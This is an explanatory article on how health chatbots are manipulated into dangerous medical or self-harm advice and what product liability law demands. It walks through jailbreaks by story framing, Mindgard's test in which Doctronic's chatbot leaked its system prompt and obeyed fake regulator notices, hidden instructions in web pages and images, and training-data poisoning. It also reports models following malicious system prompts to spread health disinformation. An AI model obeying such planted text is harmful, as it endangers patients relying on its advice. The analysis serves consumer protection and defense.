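# Harmful Medical and Self-Harm Advice from Manipulated Chatbots: What Consumer Protection Requires of AI Products

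## How a chatbot can be turned against the person using it

A health chatbot answers questions about symptoms, medicines, test results or emotional distress in everyday language. Almost all current ones use a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue whatever text it receives. The chatbot may be a general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, or a narrower product that a pharmacy, clinic or start-up has built on another company's model. Any of these chatbots can make mistakes, but people can also manipulate them into giving dangerous advice that the maker meant to prevent. The manipulator may be the user, a stranger who plants text where the chatbot will pick it up, or the business that runs the product. Consumer protection laws and regulations set out what businesses owe the people who use their products, and they need to specify how much of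 this manipulation a maker must guard against.

### One stream of text

Suppose a pharmacy puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about hay fever. The pharmacy is the *operator*, the business that builds a product on a model. It writes a *system prompt*, standing instructions that customers normally don't see. These tell the model to use plain language, recommend no brand, and send anyone who takes other medicines to the pharmacist. A customer asks which tablets are least likely to make a driver sleepy. In a step called *retrieval*, the product searches the pharmacy's leaflets and a few health websites and adds the relevant passages to the question before the model answers.

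The model receives the system prompt, the conversation so far and the retrieved passages as one continuous text. It writes its answer one *token* (a word or fragment of a word) at a time, calculating which is likely to come next. The system prompt and the customer's question are both in ordinary language, as IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* explains, so the model cannot separate them by format. Nothing in the calculation enforces a separation between the pharmacy's orders and a sentence from a website either. David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that the model has no internal distinction between "data" and "instruction" and only predicts the next token.

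An older weakness in websites, SQL injection, shows why this is hard to fix. An attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with queries that reserve a place for data, so the database never runs that data as a command. Language models have no such reserved place, and David C thinks it very possible that developers will never close the gap completely. They can train a model to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a retrieved page, label outside material as such, or scan it for suspicious text. These measures make manipulation less likely to succeed, but none of them rules it out.

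### The pharmacy's chatbot under manipulation

A *safeguard* is anything in a model or product meant to stop harmful output. In the pharmacy's chatbot, the developer has trained the model to decline certain requests, the system prompt instructs it to refer some customers to the pharmacist, and a separate filter may check each answer before the customer sees it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a similar mix of safeguards for conversations about suicide or severe distress, including training the model to recognize distress and suggest crisis lines, rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models, and reminding people to take breaks in long sessions. Refusal training and system prompts work through the same next-token calculation that a manipulator is trying to influence, whereas a filter or rerouting rule can operate outside it.

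Suppose a customer asks whether a hay fever tablet goes with another medicine, and the chatbot refers the question to the pharmacist. The customer doesn't want to wait, presents the question as part of a short story, and gets a direct answer. The customer has used a *jailbreak*, which is input that a user gives a model to make it produce what its safeguards should block. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists role-play, hypothetical framing, obfuscated language and unusual phrasing among the usual techniques. They all make a request look unlike the ones the model learned to decline.

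*Prompt injection* is text that a model wrongly treats as instructions. It is direct when the user types it. If the customer types a message posing as a new instruction from the pharmacy, and the chatbot then starts recommending brands, the customer has overridden the operator's instructions without necessarily defeating any safety training. Security researchers have manipulated at least one commercial medical chatbot, Doctronic, this way. One message can be both a jailbreak and a direct injection, and many writers use the two terms loosely, but it is useful to distinguish getting around a model's safeguards from overriding the operator's instructions.

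*Indirect* prompt injection needs no cooperation from the user. For example, a company that sells honey lozenges could hide a sentence in its web page on hay fever telling any AI system that retrieves the page to mention them. If the pharmacy's chatbot retrieved that page, it would then bring up lozenges when customers asked about pollen. The lozenges are harmless, but the same method could deliver a false statement about a dose. Goh and colleagues cite experiments in which instructions hidden in web pages and emails took over applications that read them, and they warn that imported clinical notes could bring such instructions into a system connected to patients' records. In another study they cite, instructions embedded in images made models markedly worse at spotting malignant lesions.

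### Mistakes, workarounds and planted answers

When a customer gets bad advice from the pharmacy's chatbot, the cause may be any of three very different failures, and a lot of confusion in this subject comes from treating them as one.

Even when nobody has manipulated it, a chatbot can make an ordinary mistake, such as describing a sedating tablet as non-drowsy. Developers acknowledge that this happens. When OpenAI let all its adult users in the United States connect their medical records, its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reported better results on physician-written tests but still warned that ChatGPT can make mistakes and does not replace a clinician. Asking the chatbot ordinary questions and having clinicians check the answers can reveal these mistakes, and the remedy is to make the chatbot more accurate.

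A workaround is a harmful answer that a user obtains by getting past a chatbot's refusal, or by avoiding a refusal it would otherwise have given. A security tester may spend a week on this, while a distressed person may rephrase a question once, or continue a long conversation until the chatbot becomes less cautious, without meaning to attack anything. Security terms describe the distressed person poorly because they imply that the attacker and the victim are different people.

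In a planted answer, someone other than the user introduces the harmful content, and the user asks in good faith. That person may be a stranger who writes on a web page, but an operator can do it more directly by writing a system prompt that works against its own customers. Someone can also act long before the product exists by corrupting the text from which a model learns. Goh and colleagues report an experiment in which medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training text made a model more likely to produce medically harmful output. They rightly distinguish this data poisoning from prompt injection, because cleaning up the web page ends an injection, while a poisoned model carries the fault into every product built on it.

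Wrong advice about a medicine can look the same on the customer's screen whether the model erred, the customer coaxed it or a stranger planted the advice. Telling these causes apart requires a record of everything the model received, including the system prompt and the retrieved pages. This is one reason David C advises developers to log enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output. Even a complete log has limits, since Goh and colleagues note that a fault from poisoned training can look like an attack on the running system. If a developer keeps only the visible conversation, both the developer and a court will often be unable to tell which kind of failure occurred.

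### Who asks, and who bears the harm

When someone misuses a chatbot to write a fraudulent email or malicious software, the user gains and a third party suffers, so a refusal protects the third party. With health advice, the person who asks is usually the person who takes the tablet, skips the appointment or acts on the answer about self-harm. The main exceptions are parents and carers, who ask on behalf of someone else. The familiar argument that users who break the rules have only themselves to blame is therefore weaker here, because the safeguard was there to protect those users.

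Roughly a fifth to a third of American adults use chatbots for health questions, with survey figures varying largely because the surveys ask different things. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to find out what is causing a symptom, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives 20% for "medical advice" in February. West Health (2026), with the polling firm Gallup, found one adult in four in late 2025, or more than 66 million people, and KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, found 32% over the past year. Worldwide, more than 300 million people a week bring health questions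 to ChatGPT alone, up from 230 million in January, according to company figures reported in July in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

Fewer people turn to chatbots when they are in emotional distress, but those who do tend to be younger. KFF found that 16% of adults, and 28% of those under 30, had asked an AI tool about their mental health in the past year. Pew Research Center found that one in ten adults uses chatbots for emotional support or advice. An earlier Pew study found that 12% of American teenagers do, as reported in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* (Silberling, 2026).

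The main figure for the most serious cases comes from OpenAI itself, which estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports more than 800 million regular users, so that share would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) has since put weekly users above one billion, which would raise the number to about 1.5 million if the share has held. It may not have, since the estimate is more than a year old. OpenAI also cautioned that because these conversations are so rare, a small change in the detection method can change the result a great deal, and that a detector sensitive enough to be useful will also flag some people who are in no danger.

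Many of these people cannot judge the answers they receive. In a 2024 KFF poll, half of those who used AI were not confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's answers. Yet in the 2026 poll, 69% of those who had asked about physical health said they trusted AI tools on the subject a great deal or a fair amount. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 95% of chatbot health users consider the answers at least somewhat helpful. This shows satisfaction but is very little evidence of accuracy, because users would probably also find a planted answer helpful if it were written in fluent, sympathetic prose.

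A doctor could catch the error, but many users don't see one. KFF found that only 58% of people who had consulted AI about physical health later followed up with a health care provider, and only 42% of those who had consulted it about mental health did. Cost explains part of this, since about one user in five gave the price of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI instead. Some of the questions are serious. Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 46% had asked about the side effects of medicines, according to HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information*. A Texas woman on weight-loss injections told the Associated Press, in a story carried by PBS (2026), that when she has a question about a symptom, she consults ChatGPT instead of calling her doctor.

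### The principle and its two hard words

A product should not be easy to turn against its user. Medicine makers have followed this principle for decades. A child-resistant cap slows down a toddler, and a tamper-evident seal shows a buyer whether someone has opened the bottle. Neither will stop a determined adult with tools, nor is it expected to. Product law has a similar principle, which depends on whether the maker should have foreseen the misuse or tampering. Applying the principle to a chatbot requires defining what counts as "easy" and what counts as being "turned" against its user.

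"Easy" has to be a matter of degree. If David C is right that developers can reduce prompt injection but perhaps never eliminate it, a rule that demanded immunity would ban every health chatbot. That may be the correct result for some uses, and David C also advises against using a language model where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. How easy a manipulation is depends on how much skill, time and persistence it takes, and on how many people it reaches. A jailbreak that works once in a hundred attempts will frustrate most people who try it. But if a planted web page works in one conversation out of a hundred and the chatbot retrieves it for 100,000 people, about a thousand of them will get a bad answer without having tried to manipulate the chatbot.

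A company can also make its chatbot very hard to manipulate by having it refuse nearly everything. But then a nurse checking a drug interaction or an uninsured patient with a rash can't get a useful answer. A standard for what counts as "easy" to manipulate therefore has to treat *over-refusal*, which means declining or diluting answers to legitimate questions, as a harm in its own right.

To show that somebody turned a chatbot against its user, one has to know what it would have answered without the interference. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives the same wrong advice about a tablet with or without the planted page, the page had no effect and the failure is an ordinary mistake, even if the page was malicious. The word "turned" also leaves open who is responsible. It easily covers a stranger who plants text or an operator who writes a hostile system prompt. It fits less well when a person in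 despair asks a fourth time, in slightly different words, and gets an answer. Many of the disputes about self-harm depend on whether the principle protects that person.

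## Listing who could manipulate the product, with the cases on record

To work out who could manipulate a product, the assessor first lists everything the model reads before it answers: the system prompt, the user's messages and uploads, retrieved pages, saved memories and notes from earlier conversations. The assessor then records who can add text to each. For the hay fever chatbot, this gives the customer, the pharmacy and anyone who writes for a website the product searches. The model's training text also belongs on the list, although nobody at the pharmacy will ever see it. Assessors who start by imagining attackers tend to list little besides a hacker, and they leave out the pharmacy itself.

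The assessor then asks what each of these people controls, who would be hurt, whether the victim could notice, and who could have prevented it. Often more than one party could have prevented it.

| Manipulator | What they control | Who is hurt | Could the victim notice? | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Their own messages, uploads and answers to the chatbot's questions | Usually the user, sometimes a child or patient in their care | Users know they pressed for an answer, but often can't tell that it is dangerous | The model's developer, through training; the operator, through filters and limits on what the product can do |
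| Outsider | Web pages, documents, images or links that the product reads | Any user whose question brings in the planted text | Rarely, because the text is hidden and the answer reads normally | The operator, by restricting and checking sources; the developer, through training |
| Operator | The system prompt, the sources and the choice of model and filters | Potentially every customer | Rarely, because customers don't see the system prompt | The developer, by training the model to refuse and by policing its customers |
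| Poisoner of training data | Text that a developer collects for training | Users of every product built on the model | No, and the operator usually can't either | The developer, by screening the training text |

The rows can overlap, because someone else may later rely on text that a chatbot writes. The inventory should therefore trace the product's outputs as well as its inputs. If a product saves a memory or drafts a note for a doctor, a manipulation that began with one user can outlast the conversation. This happened in the best-documented case of a manipulated medical chatbot, which involved the New York start-up Doctronic.

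### Doctronic's public chatbot

Doctronic runs a free, anonymous health chatbot on its website, and users can then pay $39 for a video visit with a physician. The company says tens of thousands of people use the chatbot every day. In January 2026, the state of Utah announced that Doctronic's AI would also renew prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called this the first state-approved program in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

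Mindgard, a security firm that grew out of Lancaster University, tested the public chatbot that same month. The firm sells tools for finding weaknesses in AI systems, so it benefits commercially from alarming results. According to MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah’s Rx Refill Bot* (2026), its researchers first got the chatbot to disclose parts of its system prompt, then gave it fake notices from a nonexistent medical authority, which it accepted as new guidance. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), which first reported the story on March 4, said that the chatbot tripled the usual dose of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and repeated a false claim that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said such systems were among the easiest he had ever broken.

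Mindgard's commercial interest is a reason to discount Portnoy's adjectives, but it gives little reason to doubt the finding itself, because Doctronic did not dispute it. Doctronic's co-chief executives, Matt Pavelle and Adam Oskowitz, told MedCity News that this kind of manipulation was already well understood and affects language models in general. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, agreed that the fault lies with the whole industry. But a maker that describes a weakness as well known will find it hard to argue later that nobody could have foreseen its use.

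Doctronic also had early warning. Mindgard says it contacted the company's support team on January 23 and received an automated message on January 25 saying the issue was resolved. On January 27, Mindgard wrote back that the flaws remained and that it planned to publish, and the ticket was closed again on January 29. Pavelle told Axios that the company welcomes responsible disclosure and attacks its own systems as part of continuous testing. Both accounts can be true if security reports went to a help desk that handled them as routine support requests. An assessor can easily check for this by asking where a warning from outside the company would arrive and who would read it.

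Most of the changes lasted only for the session in which the researchers made them, so they could not affect other users, a point Pavelle stressed. But SC Media reported that the researchers also got altered information into a SOAP note, a standard format for clinical records. Doctronic's chatbot can prepare such a note for a clinician, who sees the summary but may not see the conversation behind it. Pavelle responded that a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorizing it. That review is a real safeguard, but the physician relies partly on the note, so the manipulation can affect the review too.

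In the table's terms, Mindgard acted as a user. An ordinary user would have little reason to invent a regulator, and would mainly endanger themselves by doing so. The people most likely to try are those who want a particular drug or a particular answer about harming themselves. The lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, also belongs in the user category. The Doctronic test is relevant to outsiders too, because a chatbot that accepts a false notice from a user might accept the same notice from a web page, although Mindgard's published results do not show that it would.

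### The reply that the pilot was separate

Doctronic and the state both answered that Mindgard had tested the wrong product. They said the prescription service is separate from the public chatbot, works from a fixed list of drugs and cannot handle controlled substances such as OxyContin. Garraghan replied that his firm could not prove or disprove that a separate version existed.

The contract supports much of the company's case. Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists 192 drugs and forbids the AI to renew any others. The company's proposal, which is part of the agreement, excludes controlled substances, new prescriptions and changes to existing treatment. The AI may renew a prescription only for 30, 60 or 90 days. Pavelle told MedCity News that a researcher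 might persuade the chatbot to *say* that it would prescribe something else, but that this could not alter the code that issues prescriptions. If the product works as he describes, this is a strong defense, because the limit is outside the language model and no prompt can change it.

In the pilot, the defense leaves patients a way to manipulate the AI through their answers to its medical questions. A patient proves their identity through an outside service and photographs an old prescription label or pill bottle. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, an electronic prescription network, for a more recent prescription and sends the case to a physician if the dose or schedule differs, so a patient would struggle to invent a prescription. Next, the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and whether the patient has had the necessary blood tests, and the patient controls most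 of what the model reads at this stage.

A patient who suspects that an honest answer will delay a renewal can give a convenient one instead, without any jailbreak. Patients aren't always truthful with doctors either, but a doctor can look up the blood test. *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarizes a *JAMA Internal Medicine* article that found nothing in the public materials to show that the system can access laboratory results or physicians' notes. The list includes a thyroid medicine and a heart failure medicine that require blood tests for safe use. Pavelle joked to MedCity News that he doubted there was a large black market for statins. He was probably right, but a drug with no resale value can still harm the patient who takes it.

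The state's own assessment has a similar gap. In a status note written about three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged the Mindgard report and concluded that the guardrails "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users", but typical users don't manipulate chatbots. The agreement's benchmarks measure how often the AI approves a request, how often physicians agree with it, whether prescriptions reach the pharmacy and how satisfied patients are, but not how well the AI resists manipulation.

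The agreement also states that it does not apply to any other service on Doctronic's website. The drug list, the identity check and the state's monthly reports therefore do not protect the public chatbot, which Mindgard did manipulate and which far more people use. The reply answers the charge that someone could obtain opioids through the pilot by deception, but not the charge that the company's main product could be manipulated into giving dangerous advice.

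### A state sandbox or the FDA

Utah's program is a *regulatory sandbox*, in which a state temporarily suspends certain rules so that a company can try something new under supervision. Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a medical license, provided the company keeps to the terms. Either side can end the agreement at any time.

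The state argues that this is how it learns what rules to write. In its April reply to the medical licensing board, Utah Department of Commerce (2026) said that several medical professionals had rigorously reviewed the pilot before launch and suggested many changes, and that the state would report the resulting data to the legislature. There is also a real need for the service. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least some areas, according to Doctronic's proposal, and patients who cannot renew a medicine in time may go without it.

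*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that members of the licensing board learned of the program from the news, and that 11 of them asked the state in March to halt it because of possible side effects and drug interactions. The five-member board overseeing the program consisted of AI specialists, none of them doctors. In April, KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reported that the state had refused. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internists and medical students, urged the licensing board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

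The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) drew on the Mindgard test to argue that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should set the rules for automated prescription renewals, because a state commerce department could not be trusted to catch the risks. It accepted that there is a real case for such renewals. The disagreement is partly about whether the AI counts as a practitioner or a device. States license the people who practice medicine, while the FDA regulates medical devices, which can include software, and a program that renews prescriptions seems to have features of both.

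The agreement does not settle this. It waives only state rules, leaves federal law in force and makes Doctronic responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). So the federal agency with experience in testing medical products is staying out, while the state office overseeing Doctronic relies heavily on the company's own reports. The critics have the stronger argument on manipulation, because a sandbox that relies on incidents among ordinary patients will show very little about what a determined person, or a planted document, could do. But handing oversight to the FDA would help only if the FDA required tests for manipulation.

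### Where the pilot stands

The agreement set out three phases. Physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals before they went to the pharmacy, review the next 1,000 afterwards, and then check a monthly sample of 5% to 10%. The first phase lasted much longer than those numbers suggest. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that over the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In early July doctors were still reviewing every order, though the company expected to automate fully soon. Nonalgorithmic has since described the first two thresholds as applying to each group of medicines, which would help explain the slow progress.

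The most recent figures come from data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and published with the radio station KUER in October. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. In 13 of the renewals under review, both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over safety concerns. We can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many renewals were reviewed. Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with doctors and no adverse events, and the state is now checking those results with ten volunteer clinicians, according to Nonalgorithmic. The agreement's initial twelve months ended in late October, but the service was reportedly still running in November, which suggests that the state extended the agreement.

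Utah has widened the experiment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that Nolla Health's AI may write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. Other pilots have followed, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported that the state has also brought in outside evaluators. Manipulation is more dangerous with first prescriptions because they lack the check that best protects Doctronic's renewals, an existing prescription from a human clinician.

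### Operators who write against their own users

The instructions in Doctronic's system prompt served users' interests, and Mindgard had to work against them. An operator who wants to mislead customers has an easier task, because the model has been trained to treat the system prompt as legitimate instructions.

Modi and colleagues tested five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, in *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion Into Health Disinformation Chatbots* (2025), a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. They gave each model a system prompt telling it to answer health questions falsely, in an authoritative tone and with invented scientific references. They then asked each chatbot ten health questions twice, and 88 of the 100 answers were disinformation. Four of the models gave a false answer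 every time, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 cases.

A person using one of these chatbots would have had almost no chance of noticing the manipulation, because the questions were ordinary, the system prompt was invisible, and the references looked like the kind careful readers are taught to ask for. The researchers also found public chatbots already producing health disinformation in OpenAI's GPT Store, where anyone can publish a customized version of ChatGPT. So people had already used this method outside the laboratory, although the finding does not show how many users believed the disinformation.

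All five models are now out of date. In 2026 the same group tested six consumer platforms, and this time only Claude and ChatGPT resisted fully. Those two may still be vulnerable, because a test can only cover the instructions that the testers thought of. A prompt that plays down one side effect of one product would be harder for a model to spot than an order to lie about everything. Still, if two companies can make their products refuse such orders, the makers of the other four cannot easily claim that refusal is technically impossible.

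The developer's power to prevent this depends on how it supplies the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can look for abusive system prompts and close the accounts that use them. If it publishes the model for anyone to download, as Meta did with the one in the 2025 study, an operator can run it privately and even train it to stop refusing requests. For such products the table's last column is nearly empty, and protection has to come from whoever distributes the chatbot or from the law.

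### Text planted in training data, images and memories

Someone can poison training data without access to the product or the company that built it. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with false statements about vaccines and trained a small model on the result. Harmful content in its output rose by 4.8%. The false statements came from about 2,000 fabricated articles, which cost around five dollars to generate.

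The increase is modest, and the study inserted the articles directly into the training data, whereas a real poisoner would have to get them past a developer's selection and filtering. More worryingly, the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, so a buyer who compares products by their exam scores would not detect the poisoning. Checking a model's output against a database of established medical relationships worked better, catching about 92% of the harmful content. An operator can add such a check without knowing how the model was trained.

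An outsider who plants text for a finished model to read can target an attack much more precisely. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (*Nature Communications*, 2025), Clusmann and colleagues placed instructions inside medical images, sometimes in lettering too small or faint for a person to see, and asked four models that can read both pictures and text to describe the images. All four were susceptible across 594 attacks, and models that could otherwise find a lesion failed to report it. Anyone who handles an image before the model does could carry out this attack. The patient could not notice, and a doctor could do so only by reading the scan independently, which is the work the model is supposed to save. A separate experiment in *JAMA Network Open* tested injected text in conversations about medical advice.

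These were all experiments, but companies have begun planting text for real assistants too. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers described links that offer to summarize a web page with an AI assistant but also instruct the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. They found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, some of them promoting health services. If the assistant saves the instruction, it may favor that company weeks later, when the user asks an unrelated question and has forgotten the link. With such a link, the honey lozenge company would not have to wait for the pharmacy's chatbot to retrieve its page.

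Microsoft counted attempts, not assistants that obeyed or people who took bad advice. Neither its report nor the experiments on images and training data documents a patient injured by an outsider's planted text. Utah's status note recorded no serious safety incident in the Doctronic pilot, but it covered only the first few months, when a human was authorizing every prescription. The lack of a documented injury is weak evidence of safety, since a patient who fell ill after following planted advice would probably assume the chatbot had made an ordinary mistake, if they connected the illness with the chatbot at all.

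## What product law demands when misuse or tampering is foreseeable

A patient who did trace an injury to a chatbot could seek compensation under product liability law, which makes the maker of a defective product pay for the harm the defect causes. Under strict liability, the patient does not have to show that the maker was careless. Some defects are production errors, like the one soda bottle in ten thousand that explodes. A *design defect* is a danger in the design itself, so every unit sold has it. If a chatbot is too easily manipulated, the fault is in its design, because every customer gets the same model, system prompt and filters. The difficulty is deciding how much manipulation a chatbot should be able to withstand.

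### Barker v. Lull and its two tests

In August 1970, Ray Barker was lifting lumber with a high-lift loader at a University of California building site. He had little training and was filling in for the regular operator, who had called in sick because the planned lifts frightened him. When the load seemed to tip, Barker jumped off the loader and falling lumber hit him. He blamed the loader's design, which had no seat belt, roll bar or stabilizing arms. The manufacturer argued that he had misused the loader on ground too steep for it. The trial judge defined a defective design for the jury as one "unreasonably dangerous for its intended use", and the jury found for the manufacturer, ten to two.

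The Supreme Court of California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978) overturned a verdict for the maker of a loader, partly because the jury had been told to consider the loader's "intended" use. The jurors might have thought that nobody intended an inexperienced worker to run the loader, although the maker could well have foreseen it. The court held that a design has to be safe for its reasonably foreseeable use, and that makers must design products "with recognition of the realities of their everyday use". *Foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the maker did not intend but should have expected, therefore does not by itself excuse the maker. Rephrasing a question after a chatbot refuses to answer is a clear example, since developers train their models to withstand it. An operator cannot end the case by pointing to terms of use that forbid it.

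However, foreseeability only allows the claim to proceed. The injured person must still establish a defect, and the court set out two ways to do so.

Under the *consumer-expectation test*, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. The test suits cases of planted text, because nobody who asks a pharmacy's chatbot about a tablet expects a stranger's hidden sentence to determine the answer. It also lets an injured person rely on circumstantial evidence when the exact fault can't be identified after the accident, which would help a patient if the chatbot's records were poor. The test is less useful for jailbreaks, because ordinary people have no settled idea of how many rephrasings a chatbot should withstand. The court quoted a law professor who said that a consumer often "would have no idea how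 safe the product could be made".

The *risk-utility test*, which the Supreme Court of California called risk-benefit, covers such cases. Once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court put this burden on the maker because the maker has the technical knowledge. The jury may consider how serious and how likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would cost, and any drawbacks it would have for the product and its users. The court also allowed juries to judge with hindsight, so a company that took every reasonable precaution can still lose.

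California courts still use both tests, according to a 2017 appeal decision quoted by the legal research company Alexi. Many other states require the injured person to prove that a reasonable safer design existed. A developer whose product would pass in California is therefore likely to be in a reasonable position elsewhere, but passing in another state doesn't mean the product would pass in California.

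An injured person can also claim a *failure to warn*, meaning that the product lacked adequate warnings or instructions. The usual notice that a chatbot can make mistakes covers ordinary errors. It does not tell customers that repeating a refused question may produce a less safe answer, or that a stranger's text may appear in the reply. But a better notice would not necessarily defeat a claim about the design. In an earlier case that the court cited, a lawn mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though the hole was obvious. A warning is also a poor safeguard for somebody in a suicidal crisis, who may not be weighing risks.

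The user's own conduct also affects liability. In *Daly v. General Motors*, another 1978 case, a driver died in a crash during which a door latch allegedly failed. The latch did not cause the crash, but the family argued that the driver would have survived if it had held. The Supreme Court of California allowed juries to reduce a strict liability award in proportion to the victim's own fault. The case is relevant to self-harm because a chatbot seldom causes the original despair but may make the outcome worse, and because the maker will often blame the user.

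### The risk-utility test with numbers

In a hypothetical case, a company's medicines chatbot handles two million conversations a year. The developer has trained the model to refer questions about risky combinations to a pharmacist, but nothing checks its answers. A customer gets the referral, then asks again as part of a story, and the chatbot approves a harmful combination. The customer takes it and ends up in the hospital. The customer's lawyer argues that the company should have added a separate program to compare each answer with a database of known interactions and block any that conflict with it.

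The customer first has to show that the design caused the injury. The log contains the referral, the second attempt and the answer, and an expert shows that the database check would have stopped it. The burden then passes to the company, which has to address the five factors:

1. **Gravity.** A harmful combination can put someone in the hospital or kill them.
2. **Likelihood.** In 1% of conversations, or 20,000 a year, a user tries again after a referral. One attempt in ten succeeds, which makes 2,000 dangerous answers. One in a hundred of those leads to a serious injury, so the design causes 20 injuries a year.
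3. **Feasibility.** The check already exists and catches 80% of the dangerous answers. That leaves 400 answers and 4 injuries.
4. **Cost.** The check costs $200,000 a year, or ten cents a conversation.
5. **Drawbacks.** The check also blocks 0.5% of legitimate answers, about 10,000 a year. If one in 5,000 of the people affected suffers serious harm for want of an answer, that adds 2 injuries.

The company might also have considered a stricter version of the check, which catches 95% of dangerous answers but blocks 10% of legitimate ones.

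| Design | Dangerous answers a year | Injuries from them | Legitimate answers blocked | Injuries from blocking | Total injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 2,000 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Moderate check | 400 | 4 | about 10,000 | 2 | 6 |
| Strict check | 100 | 1 | about 200,000 | 40 | 41 |

The moderate check prevents 14 injuries a year at roughly $14,300 each. The company's design is probably defective, because the company would struggle to persuade a jury that saving ten cents a conversation was worth 14 hospitalizations a year. If the lawyer had relied on the strict check instead, the company would have a good defense, because that check would have injured twice as many people as the existing design.

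The least reliable number is the one in 5,000, because people who get no answer rarely report what happened next. If the true figure were one in 500, the moderate check would cause 20 injuries while preventing 16, and the company would win. The court set no formula, and juries don't have to decide by arithmetic like this. But the maker bears the burden of proof, and a company can't meet it if it has never measured how often its refusals fail or how many legitimate questions it turns away.

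### Europe's new Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and expressly covers software, whether it runs on a customer's phone or a company's servers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states must write it into national law by the same date, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Older products stay under the old law, but a substantially modified product counts as new, and a software update can be a substantial modification. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules if its operator replaces the model and the change raises the risk and alters the product in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee.

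Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the people it is meant for, which for a mental health app would include people in distress. The Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, count misuse "that is not unreasonable under the circumstances" as foreseeable use, such as a machine operator's lapse in concentration or the behavior of children. They also describe foreseeable use as the result of "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That surely covers asking a refused question again in different words, but it might not cover a week of systematic attacks by a hobbyist.

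Courts must also consider cybersecurity requirements that affect safety, and a recital adds that a security vulnerability can make a product defective. Susceptibility to prompt injection is an obvious candidate for such a vulnerability. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a maker cannot exclude or limit its liability to an injured person by contract.

The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the Directive makes this easier. Once the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker fails to do so, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or obviously malfunctioned. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that a defect,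 or its link to the damage, is likely. The injured person doesn't have to explain how the AI works to get this help, and the maker can rebut each presumption.

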